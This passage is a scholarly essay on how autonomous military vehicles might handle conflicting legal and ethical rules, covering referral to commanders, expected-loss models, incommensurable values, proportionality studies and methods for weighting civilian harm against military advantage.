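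The first reason is that laws differ in kind. Some are commands that attach one action to one condition, like a line in a computer program. Others grant permissions or set requirements within a practice, as the rules of chess do for people who choose to play. Laws also range from concrete to very abstract. An order to hold 5 knots at night in a whale reserve needs almost no interpretation, while a rule to treat people with respect implies countless narrower rules that nobody has listed. People handle these differences by intuition, but a programmer has to state them. Even a computer's operating system, which contains only concrete commands, can take about 100 million lines of code.

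The second is that key words in the law are vague. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces fighting at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule can be very restrictive or very permissive, depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read. Schieman cites research suggesting that people judge what is reasonable by social norms, which vary between communities. Speakers also leave out exceptions they expect listeners to supply. When Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he means roughly that the boy should never hit anyone who isn't physically harming him, and he finds it hard to state the exceptions precisely.

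The third is that people can't apply most laws from their text alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". In its 1956 manual, the US Army interpreted this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head, which someone who had read only the regulations would be unlikely to guess. These interpretations also change over time.

Schieman's main example of a conflict concerns medical vehicles. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 makes the red cross and red crescent the marks of protected medical personnel and vehicles. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even when these seemed to be providing life-saving care. The legal justification was that a vehicle without the emblem was not a prohibited target. The military reason was that insurgents used unmarked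 vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight. But firing on people who are treating the wounded defeats the purpose of the protection. Schieman concludes that the two rules cannot be reconciled just by reading them, and that different levels of command may weigh the mission and the humanitarian purpose differently.

The legal justification is open to dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that medical vehicles are protected because of their function, and that the emblem only makes the protection visible. On that view, some of the attacks that these rules of engagement permitted may have been unlawful. A priority order that puts the Convention above rules of engagement would therefore help only after someone had decided what the Convention protects. The example also weakens the case for trusting people to do better, since people wrote those rules of engagement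 and soldiers fired under them.

### Compliance without understanding

Schieman considers the reply that understanding doesn't matter because commanders may only need machines that behave lawfully, whether or not anything inside the machines amounts to following a rule. He has some sympathy for this view and accepts that such machines might leave all sides considerably better off than human soldiers do. He gives a two-part answer, which he does not present as a full refutation.

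The first argument is philosophical. According to the philosopher Paul Boghossian, an agent follows a rule only if it accepts the rule and acts in conformity with it, and its acceptance explains that action and makes it rational. Schieman gives the example of wearing shoes while he types. He conforms to a possible rule that requires shoes at the computer, but he isn't following one. He adds that in criminal law, too, intent matters as well as outward conduct.

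The second part is about reliability. A machine trained on examples of lawful attacks, without being given the laws, would at best learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians. Schieman sees a vast moral difference between a ban that always holds and one that holds other things being equal. Nobody can fully inspect what such a machine has learned, so its operators could not be confident which ban it had learned. He also argues that learned systems do well on cases similar to their training examples but poorly on unfamiliar ones, and war produces many unfamiliar cases.

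The second part is much stronger. A villager whom a machine spares benefits equally whether the machine understood the law or merely complied with it, but has good reason to care whether it will comply in future, in circumstances nobody trained it for.

The reliability argument applies mainly to machines that learn only from examples. The ethical governor and rulebooks contain written prohibitions that people can inspect, so their difficulties are vague words and interactions between rules. Schieman was writing when ChatGPT was new. Language models can now work directly from written law, which makes his contrast between explicit rules and learned patterns less clear. Vague wording is still a problem. In the tests of model specifications described above, the language models acting as judges often disagreed about what the principles meant. That study did not compare them with human lawyers,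 who also disagree about what words such as "excessive" mean.

Schieman himself says that whether machines will overcome these difficulties is an empirical question. His argument supports caution about delegating such conflicts to software, but the case for leaving them to a person also requires a practical way to refer them and some reason to expect that the person will decide better.

### Mission plans that refer conflicts to command

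Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have designed mission plans that can refer a conflict to a commander. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes an early version for underwater vehicles, with software organised like a submarine's crew. The lowest level controls the rudder and engines. The middle level carries out tasks such as searching an area, and records the vehicle's surroundings. The top level acts as the commanding officer. It chooses the next goal without arithmetic, based only on whether the current goal has succeeded, has failed or can no longer continue without breaking an ethical constraint.

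One of their example missions goes like this:

1. Search area A. If the search succeeds, go to step 2; otherwise, go to step 3.
2. Take a sample there. If this succeeds, go to step 3; otherwise, return.
3. Search area B, then go to step 4 whatever the result.
4. Meet a second vehicle, then return whether or not the meeting succeeds.

This plan has 18 possible sequences, counting the success or failure of the return, so a person can test every one before the vehicle leaves port and know which goal follows each result.

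Constraints add a yes-or-no check to each task, such as whether the vehicle is outside a hazardous area. A supervisor, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors must be able to supply the answer. The researchers tested the logic with a program that let a person type the answers. In one run, the person answered that neither area could be searched ethically. The program skipped the first search and ended the mission after the second answer.

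The 2013 design treated breaching a constraint as failing the task, but the researchers suggested giving it a separate outcome. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, adopt that structure, so each goal can lead to a different next step on success, final failure or an imminent breach. This is useful because a vehicle that finds nothing in area A should probably search elsewhere, while one about to break a rule may need to stop and ask. The plan can, for instance, require consultation with a human commander before the use of lethal force.

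The 2013 paper gives the example of an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine preserve where entry is illegal. The pursuing vehicle either abandons the mission and returns to base or refers the decision to command. In the second case, a commander can decide whether the chase justifies entering the preserve, and takes responsibility for the decision.

The newer framework also lets software formally verify that each vehicle is capable of its assigned goals, and prove that no possible run of the mission violates a constraint. The proofs assume that the vehicle can recognise an imminent breach. Brutzman and colleagues also assume that the mission plan has already resolved any competing ethical priorities. Their design therefore provides a dependable way to refer a conflict to a person, but leaves the method of resolving it to the people who write the plan or receive the referral.

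Returning to base is a sensible default for a vehicle chasing a submarine, but a poor one for the drone ship with a sailor overboard, because the ship would leave the sailor behind. Proportionality is also hard to turn into a yes-or-no check. The underwater setting avoids some of these problems because, as Brutzman and colleagues point out, few civilians are at risk there compared with land or air. But radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle may have to surface to consult anyone, and the submarine could be gone by the time the vehicle gets an answer.

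### When asking is worth the delay

A ship that can reach a person still needs a rule for when to do so. In terms of expected loss, it should refer the choice if

*L*(person) + *L*(delay) < *L*(system)

where *L*(person) is the expected loss from the person's choice, *L*(delay) is the extra loss from waiting for it, and *L*(system) is the expected loss of the best action that the system can choose itself.

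Suppose a convoy loss counts as five times as bad as losing the people in the water (*r* = 5). The patrol ship would then send the drone, with an expected loss of 0.55. Now suppose the convoy risks in the original table are averages over two cases. There is a 20% chance that a submarine is nearby. If one is, the chance of a convoy loss is 6% if the ship stays, 56% if it goes and 21% if it sends the drone. Without a submarine, the chance is 1% whatever the ship does. As before, the figures are invented.

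| Action | Expected loss with a submarine | Expected loss without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | **0.90** | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Go | 2.90 | **0.15** | 0.70 |
| Send the drone | 1.35 | 0.35 | **0.55** |

The ship's sensors cannot determine whether there is a submarine, but a commander ashore has other sensors that can. The commander would keep the ship with the convoy if there was a submarine and send it to the people if there wasn't. The expected loss would then be 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30, which is 0.25 lower than the ship could achieve alone. If each minute of waiting adds 0.01 to the expected loss, asking is worthwhile as long as the answer arrives within 25 minutes. If the commander had no more information than the ship and used the same weights, asking would only add delay.

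An unreliable radio link makes asking less attractive. Suppose the ship gets an answer after 10 minutes with probability *c*, and otherwise gives up at that point and sends the drone. It pays for the delay either way, but benefits from the commander's knowledge only if the answer arrives. Asking is then worthwhile only if

*L*(delay) < *c* × (*L*(system) − *L*(person))

With these numbers, the ship should ask only if 0.10 is less than 0.25*c, meaning the chance of an answer is above 40%. If jamming has cut the link completely, waiting 10 minutes raises the expected loss from 0.55 to 0.65.

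An enemy is most likely to jam the radio during an attack, so an estimate of *c* from quiet patrols would be too optimistic when the ship most needs advice. The ship can reduce the harm from waiting by preparing the drone while it asks. A commander can also give instructions before the link drops, but those instructions are more rules, and they too can fail in unforeseen cases.

An officer's attention may be as scarce as radio contact. Suppose ten ships refer similar conflicts to one officer at the same moment, and the officer needs four minutes for each. The sixth ship gets its answer after 24 minutes and still benefits slightly, but the seventh would wait 28 minutes and would do better to act alone.

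The commander may also make mistakes. A commander who always chose wrongly, going when there is a submarine and staying when there isn't, would have an expected loss of 1.10. With a 10-minute delay and a working link, referral stops being worthwhile once the commander chooses wrongly more than about 19% of the time. A navy would therefore need to know how often its officers make such mistakes, which it could measure in exercises.

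### How commanders handle conflicting objectives

Experiments with British officers provide some evidence of how people handle such conflicts, but no error rate. Experienced commanders mostly act as if they were maximising expected utility. But when the immediate mission conflicts with the wider campaign, their apparent rationality "often evaporates" (Smith and Dodd, 2012).

Smith and Dodd draw partly on a 2006 case study by Dodd, Moffat and Smith. In *Devolving Command Decisions in Complex Operations*, Dodd and Smith (2010) describe that line of research as analysing how commanders responded in decision experiments under uncertainty and conflicting objectives. They later studied the effects of inexperience and of personality, including attitudes to risk and open-mindedness.

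Smith and Dodd's working paper doesn't include the number of officers or the share of choices that departed from expected utility, so we can't compare their finding with the 19% in the example above. Coherent choices also aren't necessarily good ones. Officers have a practical reason to be coherent, since they expect to justify their decisions in a review after the operation.

Even so, the exception matters for the design of referral, because conflicts between objectives are the cases the ship would refer to an officer. An officer who usually decides well may be much less dependable in those cases.

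### Why the best choice jumps between extremes

The sudden switches described earlier involve no lapse in rationality. Smith and Dodd explain them with a model in which a commander chooses how intensely to engage an enemy. More intensity improves the chances of the mission but does more harm to the campaign. The value of intensity *d* is

*V*(*d*) = *w* × *S*(*d*) − *H*(*d*)

where *S* is the share of the achievable mission success that the commander expects, *H* is the share of the possible campaign harm, and *w* is how much the mission matters relative to the campaign. Both shares rise from 0 to 1 as intensity increases, but they may rise at different points.

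Suppose an engagement can have three levels of intensity. In one situation, a moderate engagement would achieve 80% of the success and cause 20% of the harm. In another, these percentages would be reversed.

| Situation | Restraint | Moderate engagement | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success comes early, harm late | 0 | 0.8*w* − 0.2 | *w* − 1 |
| Harm comes early, success late | 0 | 0.2*w* − 0.8 | *w* − 1 |

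When success comes early, moderate engagement is best for any *w* between 0.25 and 4, so commanders with quite different priorities would act alike. When harm comes early, moderate engagement is never best, and the best choice switches from restraint to a full attack as *w* rises past 1. Two commanders with *w* values of 0.99 and 1.01 would therefore do opposite things, although each maximises expected utility.

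When intensity can vary continuously, how the best choice changes with *w* depends on where mission success and campaign harm rise fastest. If mission success rises fastest at a lower intensity than harm does, the best choice moves smoothly through a range of compromises as *w* changes. If harm rises fastest at the lower intensity, then for some values of *w* the compromise is worse than the plans on either side of it, and the best choice jumps. Dodd and Smith find that this pattern holds in a wide range of scenarios, so it does not depend on one particular formula.

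The best choice also depends on how a commander explains events. In the earlier example of evacuating and securing city districts, he may blame delays on the task or on his own unit's slowness. If he blames the unit, he should expect similar delays in both tasks. Smith and Dodd show that if he also gives the two tasks equal weight, it is always best to finish the evacuation first. Another commander with the same weights who thinks the delays are peculiar to the evacuation might do better to cut it short.

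The same jump occurs in the patrol ship example if the drone becomes less useful. Suppose sending the drone carries a 0.09 chance of a convoy loss and a 0.50 chance of losing the people, instead of 0.05 and 0.30. The expected loss from sending it is then 0.09*r* + 0.50.

| *r* | Stay | Go | Send the weaker drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | **0.34** | 0.68 |
| 4.9 | 0.698 | **0.688** | 0.941 |
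| 5.1 | **0.702** | 0.712 | 0.959 |
| 12 | **0.84** | 1.54 | 1.58 |

The drone is never the best of the three options, because it beats going only if *r* is above 13.3 and beats staying only if *r* is below 1.43. The best choice switches from going to staying when *r* rises past 5. This switch raises the chance of losing the people from 10% to 60% and lowers the chance of losing the convoy from 12% to 2%.

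The weaker drone is a poor compromise, even though both of its risks lie between those of the other actions. If the ship chose at random, going 70% of the time and staying 30%, the average chance of a convoy loss would be 9%, the same as with the drone, but the average chance of losing the people would be 25%, half the drone's. At that convoy risk, a compromise can be best only if the chance of losing the people is below 25%. The original drone easily meets the corresponding condition, because it leaves a 30% chance of losing the people, while a random choice with the same 5% convoy risk would leave 45%.

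The jump comes from the available actions and their risks, so replacing commanders with software would not remove it. Software would not panic or put off the decision, and ships with identical weights and data would at least make the jump together. But two identical ships near *r* = 5 could still do opposite things if their sensor readings differed slightly.

A designer might therefore have the ship consult someone when the leading actions score almost equally but have very different consequences. Whether this helps depends on what the person can add. Suppose headquarters hasn't told the ship whether *r* is 2 or 8, and the ship considers them equally likely. With the weaker drone, the ship's best expected loss is 0.70. A commander who knows the right weight would go if it was 2 and stay if it was 8, for an average loss of 0.55. At the earlier rate, that reduction of 0.15 would justify a 15-minute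 wait. With the original drone, the expected loss would be 0.55 if the ship decided alone and 0.52 if the commander decided, so the ship would be justified in waiting only three minutes.

In this example, a person's judgement about priorities matters most when no good compromise exists. Smith and Dodd report that commanders were liable to lose their coherence in those same conditions. An officer ashore, who has staff to help and is not under fire, may cope better than a commander in the field, but Smith and Dodd's experiments did not test this.

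### Deference to machine advice

Referral may also fail because the officer approves whatever the ship recommends. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the US Army has spent several years trying out generative AI in planning and command exercises, but they describe its true effect on human thinking and decision-making as unexplored. The Army therefore has little basis for assuming that a person given such recommendations would judge them independently.

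Asking the commander is less useful if the commander tends to defer to the system. In the submarine example, the commander's knowledge lowers the expected loss by 0.25. If the commander approves the drone without using that knowledge in a fraction *h* of cases, the average reduction falls to 0.25 × (1 − *h*). With a 10-minute delay, referral is worthwhile only if *h* is below 60%. Above that, launching the drone immediately gives a lower expected loss.

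A navy could measure *h* in exercises by including some recommendations that are wrong given information only the officer has, and counting how often officers approve them. It could also have the ship send the facts and available actions first, and show its recommendation only after the officer has made a provisional choice. This takes longer, and some officers might stick with a first choice that the ship's calculation could have corrected. The exercises would have to count those errors too, and include cases with no good compromise, where an exhausted officer may be most likely to accept the ship's recommendation.

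## Whether the things at stake can be compared on one scale

When an officer takes over a conflict from a ship, the officer has to make the comparison that the ship could not. If the conflict involves a convoy and people in the water, that means comparing lives with lives, at least in part. Other conflicts require comparing lives with a bridge, or valuable cargo with a war grave. If the two things can't be measured on one scale, the weight *r* has no correct value for an officer or a program to find.

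### No common unit, or no verdict

Two things are *incommensurable*, in the literal sense, if no common unit measures both. They are *incomparable* if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other relation between them could guide a choice. Writers often mix the two up. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the words interchangeably. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that philosophers have applied the term "incommensurability" to "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

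An officer can choose between two things without a common unit for measuring them. For example, the officer can be sure that saving a crew matters more than saving the ship's furniture. But if one action puts the crew at a tiny risk and the other certainly destroys the furniture, the officer needs to know *how much* more the crew matters. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constructs that number from the officer's preferences between gambles, so it needs no natural unit. It does require that, for every pair of gambles, the officer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Incomparability would break that condition, so it is a more serious threat to weighing than the lack of a unit.

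Raz's example of such a failure is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument built on cases like this is known as the *small-improvement argument*. Here is a version for a salvage ship that can either recover a cargo or leave a war grave undisturbed:

1. Recovering a cargo worth $10 million seems neither better nor worse than leaving the grave alone.
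2. Recovering the same cargo with an extra $1,000 in it would be slightly better than recovering the original cargo.
3. The extra $1,000 does not make recovering the cargo better than leaving the grave alone.
4. If the original options had been equally good, it would have. So they were not equally good either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out several replies. One is that the officer doesn't know which option is better. Another, which John Broome defends, is that "better" is vague, like "bald", so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Ruth Chang accepts the argument but denies that it proves incomparability, because two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She asks us to compare Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's, then imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less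 creative than the one before, ending with one who is clearly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Since one small step should not turn comparability into incomparability, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Some critics suspect that this is the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

A designer can represent much of this dispute by giving the ship a range of weights. Suppose the patrol ship's officers agree only that *r*, the weight of a convoy loss relative to losing the people in the water, lies between 2 and 8. Going to the people then has an expected loss of 0.34 when *r* is 2 and 1.06 when *r* is 8, while sending the drone has expected losses of 0.40 and 0.70, so neither action is better across the whole range. If the people's risk under going fell by one percentage point, its expected losses would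 be 0.33 and 1.05, and neither action would be better even then, just as in the small-improvement argument. But staying with the convoy is worse than sending the drone at every weight in the range, so the ship can rule out staying even though the stakes are only partly comparable.

The ship must still do something. One theory of rational choice holds that an option is justified only if it is at least as good as every alternative. By that standard, neither going nor sending the drone is justified. A more permissive theory requires only that no alternative be better, so either is justified. Raz belongs on the permissive side because, as Boot (2017) notes, he held that incommensurability does not prevent a rationally justified choice.

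Permissiveness is a drawback when choices come in sequence. The ship might drop its plan to go itself in favor of a slightly delayed drone launch, then drop that in favor of going itself even later. Each switch would be permissible, but the ship would end up with a worse version of its original plan. Software can avoid this by keeping the current plan unless a new one is better at every weight in the range. Broome similarly advises that choosing one career over another commits you against worse versions of the one you rejected, unless you repudiate the choice.

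### The rate that choices reveal

An economist might answer that none of this matters in practice, because anyone who has to choose reveals a rate of exchange. Suppose that people in the water will certainly die if the ship stays and live if it goes. A navy that sends the ship when this adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a convoy loss, but not when it adds 25, is acting as if *r* were between 4 and 20, even if it refuses to state a number. More choices would narrow the range.

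Armed forces sometimes state how much civilian harm they will accept. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose military targets, uses the "non-combatant casualty value" from US military practice to set thresholds for such harm.

An exchange rate inferred from someone's choices describes their behaviour but does not justify it. A captain who decided by tossing a coin would also reveal a rate if observed for long enough. Raz's best example is of someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, refusing to treat companionship and money as exchangeable is part of being a companion, so people can find the offer insulting without thinking that companionship is worth more than any amount of money. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. Still, Raz's point may also apply to the duty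 to leave no sailor behind. A navy that published how large a gain would justify abandoning a sailor might weaken the trust that the duty is meant to create, even if its ships behaved exactly as before.

For a machine, the argument from revealed choice is stronger practically than philosophically. Software with unstable weights can cause losses that any stable weight would have avoided. This is a good reason to fix the weight, or at least keep it within a narrow range, but it doesn't show that the chosen weight is right.

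### What "excessive" means

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to compare unlike things whenever an attack endangers civilians. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, prohibits attacks expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* takes this to require a cost-benefit analysis, which is a natural reading, but the treaty doesn't provide a common scale for measuring civilian harm and military advantage.

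A ratio test would divide the expected harm *H* by the expected advantage *A* and forbid the attack if the result exceeded a limit. Deaths can be counted, but nobody can say that destroying a bridge is worth exactly 1.7 times as much as taking a hill, and the treaty states no limit. It also does not prescribe the equivalent test, in which an attack is lawful whenever *A* − *wH* is positive for some weight *w*. The two tests are equivalent because *A* − *wH* is positive exactly when *H*/*A* is below 1/*w*. In ordinary English, harm can be somewhat greater than the advantage without being excessive. The Israeli law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer proposes allowing an attack only if its realistic advantage significantly outweighs the harm, and he presents this as stricter than the present rule. Under the present rule, a commander must compare the expected harm with the expected advantage and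 not attack if the harm is excessive, but how much harm a given advantage can justify is a matter of judgement.

### Alexy's weight formula

Constitutional courts face a similar task when, for example, free speech conflicts with privacy. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has given the best-known account of how they might do it rationally. Someone must first establish, by ordinary deduction, that both principles apply to the case. Alexy (2003), in *Balancing and Subsumption*, then compares them with a *weight formula*:

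*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

*I* is how seriously the decision would affect each principle, *A* is the principle's importance in the abstract, and *R* is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Light, moderate and serious effects score 1, 2 and 4. Reliable assumptions score 1, plausible ones ½, and ones that are not evidently false ¼. The first principle prevails if *W* is above 1, and the second if it is below 1. For example, a duty to print health warnings on cigarettes interferes only lightly with tobacco companies' freedom to trade, and the health reasons for it are serious. If everything else is equal, *W* is ¼, so the duty stands.

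Alexy did not design the formula for targeting, but it is easy to try out. Suppose that bombing a bridge would plausibly cause serious civilian harm and would reliably bring a moderate advantage, and that both considerations have the same abstract weight. The result depends on the numbers behind the three labels:

| Light, moderate, serious | Civilian harm | Advantage | *W* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
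| 1, 2, 4 (Alexy's scale) | 4 × ½ = 2 | 2 | 1 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | Bomb the bridge |
| 1, 3, 9 | 9 × ½ = 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | Spare the bridge |

All three scales put the labels in the same order, but multiplication and division need more than an order. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* explains that they need a ratio scale, on which it makes sense to call one thing twice as valuable as another, and that it is doubtful constitutional values have one. If both sides had equally reliable facts, the spacing between labels would not matter, but the formula would then only favour the side with the higher label, which was already obvious. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, adds that the judge chooses the principles and assigns the weights, so a method meant to limit judges' discretion leaves much of it in place.

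Jürgen Habermas charged that balancing is irrational. In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Alexy replies that it has a rational structure, which he states as a "Law of Balancing": the greater the damage to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. A formula is no more defective for taking judgements as inputs than a syllogism is for taking premises. This seems right, and separate ratings for harm, advantage and reliability give a critic something specific to attack. But a judge can supply those ratings case by case, while a weapon that will be out of radio contact must be given either the ratings or a method for producing them before it leaves.

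### What experts do with the same case

If proportionality rested on a shared scale, people who know the rule well should judge the same attack roughly alike. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) gives a fuller account of the results in Hebrew.

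Participants read about attacks on an enemy's main headquarters and on a relatively small air base. The descriptions stated that the attacker could not gain the same advantage by a less harmful method, so that participants would not confuse proportionality with necessity. Those who considered the target legitimate could then answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number of deaths they had to name. They could also decline to answer. The table covers those who named a number.

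| Most civilian deaths allowed: median (middle half of answers) | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
| Air base | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

The experts clearly understood the rule. Most academics and officers avoided both extreme answers, while the public divided fairly evenly between choosing an extreme and giving a number. On average, individual academics and officers allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, although the officers' median was the same for both. But they disagreed on how many deaths were acceptable. At least half of the officers in the table would reject an attack on the air base expected to kill 60 civilians, and at least a quarter would accept it.

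Statman and colleagues proposed a practical test of reliability: the spread of the middle half of a group's answers should be no larger than the median. No group passed for either target. The narrowest spread was 1.15 times the median, among non-American academics judging the headquarters attack, and the widest was 5.43 times, among American officers judging the same attack. Americans gave higher and more scattered numbers than other participants. Neither academic discipline nor combat experience explained the disagreement. Irrelevant details also affected some answers. Academics and members of the public changed theirs when the question mentioned 30 deaths, and the order of the two scenarios affected academics. The researchers found no such effects among officers.

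Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the missing quantity as a coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

That is a fair conclusion about a *shared* rate, but the experiment can't rule out that each expert has a definite but different one. Kremnitzer, in a reply published with the Hebrew report, points out that participants may also have disagreed about how much military advantage the attacks would bring, which the scenarios did not quantify. Only 66 academics and 99 officers named a number for the headquarters. In an earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 331 lawyers and legal academics judged cases of targeted killing. Their judgements responded to facts that should matter, but were also strongly correlated with their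 ideological preferences. Together the two studies suggest that experts agree on which facts count for or against an attack but on little else, which is enough to recognise extreme cases but not to set a weight.

Two approaches reduce the need to weigh military advantage directly against harm to civilians. Kremnitzer would translate military advantage into lives saved wherever possible. He would also have commanders ask what loss among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy gained a similar advantage. Counting lives on both sides makes the values easier to compare but the outcomes harder to forecast, since someone must estimate how many lives destroying a headquarters will save. Amichai Cohen, a law professor who also replied to the study, thinks proportionality protects civilians mainly through procedure. Commanders must gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm,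 give warnings where possible, leave the decision to whoever has the best information about the effects on civilians, and investigate afterwards. He says no international court has ever convicted anyone of causing excessive harm when they had taken every precaution. Software could check several of these steps more easily than it could judge whether harm is excessive, though an attack that followed all of them could still kill far too many people.

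In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, some of the researchers conclude that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They turn to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. This may help in training officers, but it gives a programmer very little to implement.

### Prohibitions that no gain may override

Proportionality applies only to incidental harm. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians depends on whom the attacker is aiming at and involves no comparison with military advantage. The law does not rank civilian lives above every military gain, a relation that the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping", because it lets such gains justify some incidental deaths.

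In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick used the term *side constraint* for a limit on what an agent may do, as distinct from a goal for the agent to promote. Suppose a drone could stop a militia from murdering ten villagers, but only by deliberately killing the militia leader's young son. A system that aimed to minimise deliberate killings of civilians would kill the boy, because one is fewer than ten. A side constraint against such killings would forbid this, even though it would prevent ten murders.

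A finite weight does not reproduce an absolute ban on deliberately attacking civilians. If a system subtracts 1,000 units for each civilian it deliberately kills and one unit for each soldier lost on its own side, it would refuse to kill a civilian to save 900 soldiers but would kill one to save 1,100. It would also kill one for a 1% chance of saving 110,000, perhaps by terrorising a city into surrender. A weight of a million would only raise the number of soldiers that must be saved. With an infinite weight, any action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of a breach has an infinitely bad expected utility, so the system ranks it no better than a certain massacre. A hard constraint avoids both results by removing deliberate attacks on civilians before the calculation begins.

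Even so, a constraint against attacking civilians needs a numerical threshold when identification is uncertain. In a simulated scenario from Akay and colleagues, a weapon's sensors recognise targets with 85% precision, which means that about 15 of every 100 objects classified as targets are something else. A force that permits any error rate accepts some number of mistakes for each genuine target hit, and at this precision it accepts roughly one for every six. The constraint stops the system from choosing to attack a civilian for some gain, but the designer must still decide how sure the system must be that something is a target.

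Some philosophers find an absolute ban too rigid when the stakes are enormous. *Threshold deontology* keeps the ban until breaking it would prevent a harm of a certain size. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a "supreme emergency", such as the threat of a Nazi victory early in the Second World War, could justify bombing cities. The legal ban has no such exception.

The usual objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives saved for each person killed, then 999 people in danger do not justify the killing, but 1,000 do. Larry Alexander, an American legal philosopher who pressed this objection, also pointed out that when 999 people are in danger, someone could make the killing permissible by putting one more person at risk. Defenders answer that a vague boundary is still a boundary, just as there are heaps of sand even though no particular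 grain turns a pile into a heap. A person can accept that answer, but a program needs an exact cut-off. One might reply that the program could treat doubtful cases as forbidden.

There is a good case for giving a weapon no threshold, even for people who accept one in principle. The system would have to estimate for itself whether a catastrophe was coming. An enemy would try to falsify that estimate, and no record of past cases could help calibrate it.

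### Asking commanders for the weights

The actions that remain after the constraints are applied still need weights, which traditionally come from the people whose priorities the system is meant to reflect. An interviewer could tell a commander that the people in the water will certainly die if the patrol ship stays and certainly live if it goes, then ask for the largest extra risk of a convoy loss the commander would accept to save them. An answer of 20% makes *r* equal to 5, because 0.2 × 5 = 1, and an answer of 10% makes it 10. This is much better than asking how important convoys are on a scale of one to ten, because the commander is judging a specific trade-off.

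When there are more considerations, interviewers often use pairwise comparisons, in which the commander compares two considerations at a time. One such method is the *analytic hierarchy process*, developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty. Suppose a commander thinks that civilian harm matters twice as much as risk to troops, that risk to troops matters three times as much as damage to property, and that civilian harm matters four times as much as damage to property. These answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply that civilian harm matters six times as much as damage to property. The method finds compromise weights, here about 0.56 for civilian harm, 0.32 for risk to troops and 0.12 for damage to property, and measures how inconsistent the answers were. A large inconsistency is a reason to go back to the commander before trusting the weights.

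Neither technique can make people agree. The proportionality experiments suggest that several officers, if interviewed, would give widely different weights, and that a figure mentioned in the question could influence some of their answers. Reporting the range of weights would be more honest than averaging them, which would hide the disagreement. The switch points would then show whether the disagreement affects the decision.

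### Deriving weights from simulations

Nobody can interview a commander before each of many thousands of simulated decisions. Akay and colleagues therefore want software to calculate the weights from the simulations, using *entropy*, a measure of how evenly something is spread. They intend this mainly for testing, but suggest that an autonomous system could also run simulations, derive its own weights and decide whether to fire.

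The worked case compares two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon against an armoured formation. The simulations score "force protection", which stands for military advantage, and "proportionality". A higher proportionality score makes an attack more permissible. Scenario 2 is the more ethically complex.

| | Force protection: average (variance) | Proportionality: average (variance) |
|---|---|---|
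| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

The calculation starts with each scenario's share of the variance. For force protection, the shares are 7/9.5 = 0.74 and 2.5/9.5 = 0.26; for proportionality, they are 0.20 and 0.80. The entropy of a pair of shares is −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂), which gives 0.576 for force protection and 0.500 for proportionality. Dividing each entropy by their sum gives weights of 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality. The score is 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94 for scenario 1 and 0.54 × 8 + 0.46 × 10 = 8.92 for scenario 2, so the method favours using the weapon in scenario 1.

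Akay and colleagues also try two variants. One compares the shares of variance with those a human expert expected, and the other compares the entropies of the attributes.

| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Comparison with an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
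| Comparison between attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |

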